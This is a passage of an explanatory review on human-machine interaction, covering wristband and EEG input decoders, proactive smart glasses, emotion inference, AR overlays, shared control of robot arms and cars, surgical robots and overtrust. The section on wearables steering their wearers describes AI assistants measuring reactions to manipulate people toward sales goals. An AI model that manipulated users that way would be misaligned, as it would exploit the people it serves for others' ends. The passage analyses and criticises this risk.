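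The hard part was making one decoder work for everyone. The same pinch produces different signals in different people, and even in the same person after they take the band off and put it back on. These differences can be as large as those between a pinch and a swipe. When the team trained a separate decoder for each of 100 people, 98 got better results from their own decoder than from anyone else's.

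The team addressed this by training on many more people, from 162 for cursor control to more than 6,000 for handwriting. Participants also took the band off and repositioned it between sessions. A decoder trained on one person can rely on quirks of that person's wrist. Those quirks don't help with thousands of other people, so a decoder trained on all of them tends to learn what their pinches have in common. In the gesture decoder's later layers, recordings of the same gesture clustered more tightly regardless of who wore the band, which supports this explanation. Errors also fell steadily as the team added more people to the training data.

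The team then tested the decoders on people who had no real experience with them.

| Task | Wristband | Ordinary alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to a target | 0.66 targets a second | About 1.5 a second with a laptop trackpad |
| Making gestures | 0.88 a second | 1.45 a second with a game controller |
| Writing text | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 writing with a finger on a surface, 36 on a phone keyboard |

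Every alternative was faster, so the band is mainly useful when someone can't hold or look at a device. The gesture decoder detected the right action 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture. Participants made some of the errors themselves, since people using the game controller also pressed the wrong button. An error rate of 5% to 11% is tolerable for scrolling through messages, but a payment would need a second confirmation.

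Adjusting the decoder with 20 minutes of a new user's handwriting still improved its median performance by 16%, which would reduce an error rate of 10 characters in 100 to about 8.4. People for whom the general decoder worked badly tended to gain the most. However, a decoder adjusted to one person usually became worse for everyone else, so a shared band would need a way to identify its wearer.

### Detecting intent from brain signals

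A pinch shows that the wearer wants to select something, but some people can't pinch, and others have their hands full. *Anticipation Before Action* (Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brain signals could replace the pinch. If so, they would solve the Midas touch problem without any movement.

The study recorded 28 people with EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Participants wore a headset and looked at icons for 750 milliseconds at a time. In half the trials they knew that looking at the icon would select it, and in the other half they knew it wouldn't. Their eyes did the same thing in both cases, so eye movements couldn't explain any difference in the EEG.

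When the team trained a model on each person's own recordings, the best type of model told the two cases apart with an average accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. For people who weren't in the training data, the best model reached 69.2%.

These figures make the system look closer to practical use than it is. Suppose a wearer glances at 20 other things for every one they want to select, and the system classifies each kind of glance correctly 78.4% of the time. For each wanted selection, it would make about 0.78 correct selections and 4.3 unwanted ones, so only about 15% of its selections would be correct. A designer could still use the signal for something less drastic, such as shortening the time a wearer has to look at an icon to select it.

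The experiment has other limits. The team analysed the recordings afterwards rather than testing the system live. The system needed 64 wet electrodes, which wouldn't fit in a pair of glasses. Participants did the looking and selecting trials in separate blocks, so the personal models may have partly learned how the recording drifted over the session. Drift wouldn't explain the 69.2%, but the team tested that model on only a tenth of the participants, or about three people.

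It's also unclear what the signal means. Chiossi and colleagues focused on a slow change in voltage that builds up before an event a person expects. They conclude that it reflects uncertainty about what will happen more than an intention to act, because it was strongest when people only looked and expected no feedback. But the coefficients in their statistical model imply that it was strongest when people were selecting and expected feedback. People's task and whether they expected feedback explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the signal's strength.

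### Help that nobody asked for

Proactive assistance is help that a system gives without being asked. It can be useful when someone doesn't know to ask, for example because they haven't noticed that the last bus leaves in four minutes. The system has to detect a possible need and then decide whether it justifies interrupting them.

In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system for smart glasses and a phone that tries to predict throughout the day when the wearer needs help. Filming constantly would drain the battery, so ProAgent uses lower-power signals, such as motion and location, to determine when to take pictures. It takes one every 60 seconds by default, and every 5 seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop or a station. A multimodal model combines the picture with the location, any speech, recent events and the wearer's preferences, such as "I am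 price-sensitive". If the model predicts that the wearer needs help, it can look up a bus timetable or compare prices.

ProAgent then makes two more checks before showing a message. It compares consecutive pictures to see whether the wearer's view has stayed on the same thing, because someone walking past a pair of headphones probably doesn't want to know what they cost elsewhere. It also drops messages too similar to recent ones.

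To test the system, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of their daily lives and marked when they would have accepted help. ProAgent was up to 27.7% more accurate than rival systems at choosing when to offer help, and its rate of false alarms was up to 20.5% lower. Some rivals interrupted people a lot, so the comparisons don't show how often a wearer would find ProAgent annoying.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many interruptions. At one picture every five seconds, the system processes 720 an hour. If it offered unwanted help after 1% of them, the wearer would get about seven useless messages an hour. When Yang and colleagues removed the two final checks, the number of messages nearly doubled. A wearer would notice that difference, but a standard score that combines false alarms and missed needs hardly changed.

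Many of the false alarms were about things that only the wearer could know. One person wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for cheap groceries, and others got timetables for buses they never took. Learning from spoken complaints reduced these errors. In a later survey, 85% of the same volunteers were willing to use ProAgent in daily life. But they were rating suggestions for situations they had already recorded, and a message is more irritating when it interrupts a conversation.

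Knowing the wearer's goal makes the problem much easier. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guides people through tasks such as making tea. The wearer starts by naming the task, and the system retrieves written instructions for it. Head movements determine how often the camera takes pictures, and hand movements help show whether the wearer is starting or finishing a step. The system keeps a list of completed steps and adds to it only when most of its recent predictions indicate that the wearer has moved on.

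On pictures from existing videos, Pro²Assist identified the current step 93.6% of the time and correctly predicted whether to offer help 86.9% of the time. Its rates of missed needs and false alarms were both below 8%. The team split the pictures at random between training and testing, so some pictures in both sets probably came from the same videos, which would make the task easier. In a separate trial with 20 people wearing the glasses, the system showed a new message only when the step or the person's progress through it changed. This more than halved how intrusive its help seemed.

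False alarms waste attention and may lead people to switch the system off, as Parasuraman and Riley found with other kinds of automation. Missed needs are harder to notice. For example, someone with a nut allergy who gets used to glasses that warn them about dishes on a menu may start to assume a dish is safe when no warning appears, even though the camera may have failed to read the menu. Missing 8% of needs would be acceptable in a system that helps people make tea, but not in one they rely on to avoid allergens.

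### What faces and voices reveal about emotion

A proactive assistant would be less annoying if it could tell when its wearer was stressed or irritated. Companies have sold software that they say can infer emotions from faces and voices, but scientists disagree about whether faces and voices carry enough information to do this.

Psychologists such as Paul Ekman have argued that people everywhere show a few basic emotions with the same facial expressions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence and found the link between emotion and expression too weak to infer a person's emotion from their face. People scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke.

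*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) provides some of the best evidence for the other side. The researchers used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of event in different parts of the world. However, nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. An expression can be more common at weddings everywhere and still be a poor guide to whether a particular guest is happy.

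Both findings can be true. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time, and scowls 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time otherwise. Only the 30% is based on research. A scowl is three times as likely when they are angry, so scowling and anger are clearly linked. But out of 1,000 moments, they would scowl during 30 of the 100 angry ones and 90 of the 900 others, so a system that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about three out of four scowls.

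Similarly, a louder, higher and faster voice often shows that someone is worked up, but not whether they are furious, frightened or delighted. Context can help, since a person shouting at a football match is probably not in danger, but then much of the information comes from the match rather than the voice.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. An employer therefore can't use the microphones in a warehouse worker's glasses to score the worker's mood. The Act doesn't count tiredness or pain as an emotion, so a system may still warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep.

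The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban: the weak science and the imbalance of power between employers and staff or between schools and pupils. The second reason would still apply if the science improved, and an employee might object even more to a manager who could accurately tell when they were bored.

### Overlays and attention

A display can help the wearer catch a misunderstanding, but it affects what else they notice. Dixon and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target inside a cadaver. Some had an ordinary view, and others had the anatomy outlined on the picture. The researchers had also placed two unexpected things near the target, a screw and a serious surgical complication.

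| | Ordinary view | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the target | 4.1 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Noticed the complication | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |

The overlay roughly halved the distance from the target, but almost nobody who used it noticed anything else. The surgeons missed something the overlay didn't show, which differs from the usual kind of overreliance, where people accept a wrong answer. The outlines were correct, so a more accurate overlay wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, and might make it worse if surgeons concentrated on it even more.

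The same group later tested whether the position of the guidance mattered. In *Inattentional blindness increased with augmented reality surgical navigation* (2014), 50 surgeons and senior trainees got identical guidance, either over the main picture or on a separate screen. With the separate screen, 60% noticed a foreign object, compared with 32% with the overlay. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate, so the separate screen seems to have been better for surgeons. A cyclist in traffic might do worse with a separate screen, because they would have to look away from the road to read it.

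People may also be less suspicious of an overlay than of a chatbot. In one small study, all 16 participants doubted chatbots but not the instructions that a system overlaid on their task. This may be because an arrow attached to a real valve looks like part of the scene, whereas a chatbot's answer is clearly a claim about it. People have also heard many warnings about chatbots making things up and few about overlays. The study is too small to show how common this trust is, but it can be misplaced, because the software that places the arrow can misidentify the valve as easily as a chatbot can misread a question.

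### Could a wearable steer its wearer?

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who built an early augmented reality system for the US Air Force, argues that AI assistants could become unusually effective at manipulating people. His paper *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) compares an assistant to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and adjusts the heating to reach a target. An assistant given the goal of selling a car could make an argument, measure the person's reaction through their words, face and voice, and adjust its next argument. In later essays, he applies this idea to glasses and earphones, which can observe the wearer's whole day and speak privately in their ear.

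There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds through conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the humans.

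A much larger study suggests that adapting to the individual matters less to AI's persuasiveness than this result seems to imply. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Personalisation made little difference. Training models to persuade and prompting them to use a lot of facts and evidence mattered far more, and the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. A device might therefore be persuasive without much data about its wearer.

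The claim that devices can sense reactions is partly true. Glasses can record what the wearer replies, how they sound and what they look at, but they are much less able to identify emotions, for the reasons Barrett and colleagues give. This limit is a weaker objection to Rosenberg than it seems, because his system only needs a signal that predicts whether an argument will work. If people who pause for two seconds after hearing about a discount are more likely to buy, the software can use the pause without identifying whether it came from doubt, interest or something unrelated.

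The least-supported claim in the argument is that reading these reactions during a conversation makes persuasion much more effective. The debate studies used text, and their models adapted only to what people wrote. A test would need to compare two versions of the same spoken assistant, only one of which could use the listener's voice and gaze to choose its next sentence. There is also little evidence that a voice in the ear is more persuasive than the same words on a screen. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a voice made answers seem more accurate but didn't change whether people planned to check them.

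Rosenberg also assumes somebody will give the assistant a persuasive goal. Companies that earn money from advertising or sales have an obvious reason to do so, and wearers may find it hard to tell help from marketing. Some of ProAgent's volunteers felt its price comparisons were promotional, although the researchers had nothing to sell. ProAgent learns its wearer's preferences so that it can interrupt less, and an advertiser could use them to predict when the wearer is most likely to listen.

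If a device changed its wearer's choice once in every 50 suggestions, the wearer would probably never notice, but with a million wearers and one suggestion a day each, it would change 20,000 choices a day. Ordinary persuasion would be enough if it came from a device that people wore all day and trusted to act in their interest, so the argument doesn't depend on the near-irresistible persuasion that Rosenberg sometimes describes, for which there is no good evidence.

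## Robots that share control through touch

Someone with limited use of their arms may pick up a cup by steering a robot arm with a joystick. This is slow because the person has to both position the robot's hand and turn it to the right angle. Software can help by predicting which cup the person wants and doing some of the steering. But if the prediction is wrong, the arm starts moving the wrong way while the person is still trying to steer it, whereas smart glasses that are wrong about what their wearer wants usually just give a bad answer.

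Teleoperation means controlling a robot from a distance, even if only from across a table. "Haptic" means working through touch, force or vibration. Haptic feedback lets the operator feel what the robot's tool is touching, so a surgeon might feel a thread tighten. Haptic guidance is a force that software adds to steer the operator's hand. A surgeon who feels resistance in the handles may not know whether it comes from tissue or from the software.

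### Sharing control and trading it

In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same action at the same time. In traded control, they take turns, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot and later takes over again. These are some examples of shared control:

| Example | What the person does | What the machine does at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Steers with a joystick | Adds movement towards the object they probably want |
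| Surgical robot | Moves the instruments from a console | Pushes back near tissue that is off limits |
| Powered prosthetic hand | Tenses forearm muscles to open or close it | Adjusts the grip so that the object doesn't slip |
| Lane-keeping steering wheel | Turns the wheel | Applies a force towards the middle of the lane |

Many similar machines don't share control. According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, but a surgeon controls every movement. These robots are teleoperated, and a steering wheel that only buzzes when the car crosses a line is a warning system.

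Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, limit the term "shared control" to tasks that either the person or the robot could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes the stability control in some aircraft, which makes corrections too fast for any pilot. They do count powered prostheses, but a prosthetic hand that tightens its grip milliseconds after an object starts to slip seems closer to stability control. For trust, whether the person could do the task alone matters less than whether they can notice and correct what the machine does, and nobody can correct actions that fast.

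### Predicting a goal from half a movement

Suppose there are two cups on a table and a person has moved the robot's hand partway towards them. The simplest prediction is that the person wants the cup nearer the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this prediction "amnesic" because it ignores how the hand got there. It fails whenever someone reaches past one cup for the other.

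Their alternative uses the path so far. It applies Bayes' rule, and treats a goal as less likely the bigger the detour the person would have made on the way to it:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost of the detour)

The extra distance a detour adds is the distance traveled so far, plus the shortest distance from here to the goal, minus the shortest distance from start to goal. A more complex measure can replace distance.

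Suppose the near cup is 30 cm from the starting point and the far cup is 50 cm from it. The hand has moved 20 cm and is now 20 cm from the near cup and 31 cm from the far one. If the person wants the near cup, they have added 20 + 20 − 30 = 10 cm to the trip. If they want the far one, they have added only 20 + 31 − 50 = 1 cm. With a penalty of 0.25 per centimetre and both cups equally likely at the start, the far cup now has a probability of about 0.90, even though the near cup is still closer.

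The method assumes that people move efficiently, and they often don't. Some of the people Dragan and Srinivasa observed moved one joint at a time to keep things simple, which can look like a detour to every goal. The method also has trouble with cups in a straight line, because the direct route to the far cup passes the near one. It rates both cups as equally likely until the hand wobbles off the line, then rates the far cup as more likely, because the same wobble is a bigger detour on a short trip.

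### Blending the two commands

Once the software has predicted a goal, it calculates a movement towards it and mixes this with the person's own command:

command = (1 − α) × human + α × robot

Here α is the machine's share of control. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the robot does.

Suppose the person pushes the joystick fully towards the cup on the right (+1), but the robot predicts that they want the cup on the left (−1). If α is 0.7, the command is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the arm moves left. The person can't fix this by pushing harder, because the joystick is already at its limit. If α is 0.4, the command is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the arm moves right at a fifth of the speed the person asked for, while at 0.5 the arm stops.

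Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always escape a standstill like this by pushing in some other direction, unless the robot cancels out every possible push. So the arm won't get stuck for good, but it could still go to the wrong cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on the software's confidence in its prediction. A simple measure is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If the software measures d from the robot's hand, pulling the hand towards the wrong cup raises its confidence, so it pulls harder. Dragan and Srinivasa instead measured from the position of the person's own arm, which the robot was copying, so people could regain control by moving their arm away.

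*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that averaging two safe paths can also create an unsafe one. If someone steers a powered wheelchair left around a pillar while the software steers right, averaging the two equally sends the wheelchair straight into the pillar.

### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of setting α with eight students, who moved their own arms to make a robot grasp the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never became total. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers varied how hard the objects were to reach and whether the robot's initial prediction was right.

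Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower overall, largely because the researchers had made the robot wrong in half the tasks. When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, every participant was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode saves time overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time.

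That threshold implies that a wrong takeover wastes about five times as much time as a right one saves (0.84 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 5). The exact figure comes from eight people and one robot, so it won't apply to other machines. But it makes sense that a wrong takeover would waste more time than a right one saves, since the person has to notice and undo the mistake before doing the task.

People mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. When the task was easy and the robot was right, some preferred the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering. *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a shorter paper by Dragan and Srinivasa on the same experiment, adds that people who had seen the robot make a mistake stopped trusting the aggressive mode and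 couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

Aggressive help also made people's goals harder to predict, because people steered less precisely when the robot did most of the task. A system that takes over early may therefore lose some of the evidence it needs to correct itself.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Predict-then-blend gives little help until the software is fairly confident about one goal. But some movements are useful whichever goal the person has. If both cups are at the far end of the table, the arm can start moving forward straight away.

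In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani and colleagues developed a method for choosing a robot's movements when the person's goal is uncertain. For each possible movement, it calculates a penalty under every goal, weights these penalties by how likely each goal is, and picks the movement with the lowest total. Suppose the person wants one of two cups, and moving forward wastes 1 second whichever they want. Heading straight for the left cup wastes nothing if they want that cup, but 4 seconds if they want the right one. At even odds, heading left wastes 2 seconds on average, so the robot should move forward. It should head left only when the probability that the person wants the left cup is above 0.75.

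To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that the goal will become known after the next step, so it doesn't plan movements just to find out what the person wants. It also penalizes departures from the person's command, so the robot doesn't simply ignore the person.

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. They were significantly faster with the new method and used the joysticks less, but they tended to like it less. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave the new one 4.1 out of 7 and predict-then-blend 4.9. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer predict-then-blend) to 7 (strongly prefer the new method), the average was 2.9.

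With only ten people, these differences in preference weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike this kind of help. The participants knew they were finishing sooner with the help, but that wasn't enough to make them prefer it. One complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own.

People also used the new method in different ways. Some who liked it let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred predict-then-blend often pushed against the robot, though at least one of them was still faster with its help. A few said they might come to like the new method with practice, but the study recorded only three grasps per method, too few to test this.

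*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) tries to deal with this conflict using a robot that guides people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference. The robot uses a model of how people adapt to avoid losing their trust. This seems reasonable when someone has chosen a slow route to the right cup, but it's harder to defend if they chose that route to avoid carrying coffee over a laptop and the robot has no information about the risk of a spill.

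### Feeling the machine's force

In the systems above, the software does the blending and the person sees only the result. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) instead recommends combining forces on the control itself. In a car, the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel, and the wheel's position steers the car. The driver can therefore feel what the motor is doing and resist it.

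The motor usually acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards an angle chosen by the software. If the driver's arms also act like a spring, the wheel settles where the two forces balance:

wheel angle = (h × driver's angle + k × software's angle) ÷ (h + k)

Here h is how stiffly the driver holds the wheel and k is the stiffness of the motor's spring. This is the blending formula again, with α = k ÷ (h + k). Suppose the driver aims for +1 and the software for −1. If h is 3 and k is 7, α is 0.7 and the wheel settles at −0.4, as in the example with the cups. But the driver can feel the pull and tense their arms. If this raises h to 14, α falls to a third and the wheel settles at about +0.33.

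Haptic guidance still averages the driver's command with the system's, but the driver can immediately change how much each counts by relaxing or gripping harder. This works only if the motor is weaker than the driver.

Some systems let people feel a force without giving them this kind of control. Abbink and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft stick through which the pilot felt the autopilot's movements as disturbances. If the pilot held the stick in the centre, the autopilot flew the plane, and moving the stick added the pilot's input to the autopilot's. They argue that this makes it hard for the pilot to know when and how to disagree with the autopilot, because the stick's position no longer shows the full command sent to the aircraft.

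Correct guidance can help a lot. In the early 1990s, Louis Rosenberg, whose worries about manipulative wearables are discussed in the previous section, developed "virtual fixtures", simulated surfaces that stop an operator's hand from going where it shouldn't. One version improved performance by up to 70%. In a later driving experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, a steering wheel that guided the driver improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to watch the road by about 29%.

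Designers still have to choose how strong to make the spring. A stiff spring keeps the car closer to the software's path but, like aggressive help from a robot arm, is harder to overpower when the software is wrong. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) say in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* that drivers tend to prefer weaker guidance.

### When guidance is wrong or stops

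Griffiths and Gillespie also put obstacles in the middle of the lane, where the guidance was steering. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers hit more obstacles and had to work harder at the wheel with the guidance than without it. The drivers could see the obstacles and feel the force, and the researchers had made the guidance weak enough to overpower. So being able to feel and resist a wrong force doesn't guarantee that people will overcome it in time.

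Switching the guidance off when the driver indicates is only a partial fix, because drivers sometimes forget to indicate. Tsoi and colleagues designed a system that switches to the next lane when the driver pushes hard enough and the surroundings allow it. The driver feels as if they are pushing the car over a small hill, and indicating makes the hill less steep. The system kept the benefits of lane keeping while making lane changes comfortable.

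Della Penna and colleagues designed a system for obstacles that appear suddenly. It loosens the steering wheel around the straight-ahead position and can push it away from there, but leaves the driver to choose left or right. In a driving simulator, the system reduced crashes compared with unaided driving, and people reacted at least 0.1 seconds sooner, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 3 metres.

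Guidance that adapts its strength can make conflicts worse. Abbink and Mulder tested a system that pushed harder the further someone strayed from the software's path. Zwaan and colleagues say that this made the person and machine push against each other with more force. A car that followed the same rule would push hardest against a driver who had moved well to one side on purpose, for example to give a cyclist more room.

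Guidance can also stop suddenly. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation Bandwidth?* (2015), Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter had 32 people drive in a simulator and switched off the guidance without warning towards the end of each drive. Continuous guidance had kept drivers closer to the middle of the lane, but their steering was briefly disturbed after it stopped. Guidance that acted only when the car was more than half a metre off centre had no such aftereffect. A brief disturbance may be harmless on a straight road but dangerous on a bend. The drives were short, so the study can't show what happens when someone has relied on the system for a year.

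### Adding language and vision

The robot arms described so far chose from a short list of objects. Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAPS* (2026) blends the output of such a model with a person's steering and compares three ways of setting α. The person can take over completely, the person and the model can share control equally, or α can depend on how closely their commands point in the same direction.

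A rule based on agreement could solve the two-cup problem by returning control to the person whenever they push the opposite way. It would help less for the people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment who followed the robot without noticing, because their movements would agree with the robot's even if it were heading for the wrong object.

People can also use blending to teach the robot. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person corrects a robot as it works, and the software blends the correction with the robot's own command, carries out the result and trains the robot on it. In an older approach, the person takes over completely when they intervene. Blending may make corrections smoother, but it also dilutes them. If the person pushes +1, the robot −1 and α is 0.4, the robot learns from a movement of +0.2.

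Language lets people instruct a robot without steering it. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts casual combinations of speech, gaze and pointing. The user wears a headset and might say "bring me that" with a rough wave towards a bottle. The software lists the objects within 14 degrees of the gaze and 11 degrees of the finger, and sends the list to a language model with the transcript and a map of the home. The model suggests nine possible instructions, and the robot acts only after the user picks one.

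In the first study, 12 people gave commands in a virtual home with 7 rooms and 95 objects. The reported accuracy is 95.42%, but this counts a command as correct if the right instruction was anywhere among the nine suggestions, so it doesn't measure how often the first guess was right. The researchers also corrected the transcripts by hand where the software misheard the participants, none of whom were native English speakers, and accepted answers that wrongly split a task with several objects into separate instructions. Without these corrections, accuracy was 73.62%.

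A second group of 12 people used the complete system in their native language. When they could combine speech, gaze and pointing however they liked, they were about as fast and accurate as with speech alone, and found it less mentally demanding. When they used as few words as possible, they got instructions wrong more often on the first attempt, and half doubted that the system would understand them.

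Giving a command took about 5 seconds, but the language model then took about 15 seconds to produce its suggestions, so a task needed over 20 seconds. The study used GPT-4o, and newer models could be much faster. But even with instant suggestions, the system would be closer to traded control than shared control, since the person gives an instruction, confirms it and then waits.

### A surgical robot that takes spoken corrections

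In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot guided by language to do the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. In a test on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, the robot completed these steps every time without a person intervening to correct it.

The system has two models. About every three seconds, a planning model uses recent camera images to write the next step, such as "grab gallbladder". If it predicts that something has gone wrong, it sends a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second model turns each instruction into roughly two seconds of movement.

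To teach the robot to recover, people put it in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and showed it how to continue. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations in total.

Recovering from mistakes matters because the procedure has 17 steps. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planning model predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time. If it gave one instruction per step and any mistake ruined the operation, only about 60% (0.97^17) of operations would succeed. The model chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but it could look again three seconds later and try another.

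Eight successes are a small sample, because a robot that succeeded 70% of the time would have about a 6% chance of eight in a row. The robot was also about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It handled red dye that imitated blood, but it didn't face breathing or real bleeding.

Because the instructions are in plain language, a surgeon can also speak them, a feature Fierce Biotech highlights in its headline, *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. But the eight successful operations didn't test spoken instructions from a surgeon, because the planning model made all the corrections itself. Speech is also slow. Saying "move the left gripper closer to me" takes about two seconds, and a surgeon holding the controls could have stopped the gripper by then. Spoken corrections are probably better for fixing a misplaced clip than for stopping a blade that is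 about to cut the wrong tube.

Other researchers are developing robots that assist while the surgeon operates by hand. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests robots that manage the loose thread while a surgeon sews, and concludes that such help is feasible. Hospitals are well behind research, though. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* notes that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy.

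### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people trust robots too much comes from an experiment without shared steering. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people to a meeting room. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

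All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though it had guided half of them badly to the meeting room only minutes earlier. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* explains that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which in some cases went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

This striking result doesn't show that everyone would follow a bad robot, because only 13 people had seen it fail. Even if a fifth of people would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. The back exit was also real, so following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake. A participant could reasonably have thought that an emergency robot was leading them to a safer way out.

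People's trust in the robot was harder to justify in some smaller follow-up tests. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told people it had broken down, yet they followed it in the emergency. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

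Research on other emergencies is less consistent. Georgia Tech notes that in earlier computer simulations, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) describes some studies in which a robot's performance affected trust and others in which people quickly trusted automation too much. The difference may arise because real smoke and a real robot add pressure that a simulation lacks.

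The students who steered Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm reacted very differently to its mistakes and stopped trusting the aggressive mode. They knew which object they wanted, so they could see at once that the robot was wrong. People in a smoky building don't know which exit is safe, so they have much less to check the robot's advice against.

### Does feeling the force improve calibration?

Haptic guidance could help people calibrate their trust because it lets them feel continuously what the machine is doing. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues suggested that this would make errors easier to catch than occasional alerts do, but said nobody had proved it. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues still found no solid evidence that shared control avoids the known problems of traded control. They said this was partly because researchers, including themselves, had usually tested shared control by comparing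 it with manual control.

A better test would give two groups the same guidance with the same errors and let only one group feel it through the wheel. Researchers could then measure how often each group followed the guidance when it was right and when it was wrong. Faster or more accurate driving on a clear road is weak evidence that drivers can tell good guidance from bad, because someone who always gives in to the wheel will also do well while the software is right.

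Feeling the software steer may help, because a driver who feels the wheel turn the wrong way can react before the car has moved much. The results with sudden obstacles also suggest that force can speed up a reaction. But the force shows only where the software is steering. If the wheel pulls equally hard towards a clear lane and towards an obstacle, the pull is no evidence that the software is right, just as a voice assistant's "mhmm" is no evidence that it has understood. The driver has to look at the road to judge whether the software is right, which is much harder in fog.

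Designers could make the force more informative by weakening it when the software's confidence is low. However, some of the systems above already use a stronger force to signal danger. A driver who feels a hard pull would then have to work out whether it signals high confidence or an urgent situation, and a pull meant as an urgent warning could still be wrong.

A lack of force is also ambiguous. When the car is exactly on the software's target path, the spring doesn't pull. The wheel feels the same if the camera can't detect the lane markings and the guidance stops, so the driver may not notice the failure until the next bend.

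## Long use: the system adapts and the user checks less

In the first week with a voice assistant, someone might say "set a timer for ten minutes and call it rice". A year later they might say "rice timer", because the assistant has stored how long they cook it. The user has changed too. They give shorter instructions, may no longer listen to the confirmation, and might have to look up how long rice takes if the assistant were down.

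### What changes on each side

Many chatbots already adapt to individual users. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, let people enter details such as their job and interests, and also store memories about them to tailor later answers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, *Personalized to Persuade*, 2026). All the signals an adaptive system learns from can be misleading.

| What the system updates | Typical signal | How the signal can mislead |
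|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Statements such as "I'm vegetarian" | The person has since changed their mind |
| Memory | Facts from earlier conversations | They were asking on behalf of a friend |
| Defaults | Options they left unchanged | They were too busy to change them |
| Timing | Whether they accepted or dismissed earlier suggestions | They dismissed one because they were driving |
| Tone | Ratings, or how long they keep talking | They enjoyed an answer that was wrong |

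Shorter requests save the user effort, which is much of the point of adaptation. But they also contain less evidence about what the user wants, so the system's estimate depends more on the prior, which comes from its record of that user. If the record is wrong, a short request lacks the words that would have outweighed it.

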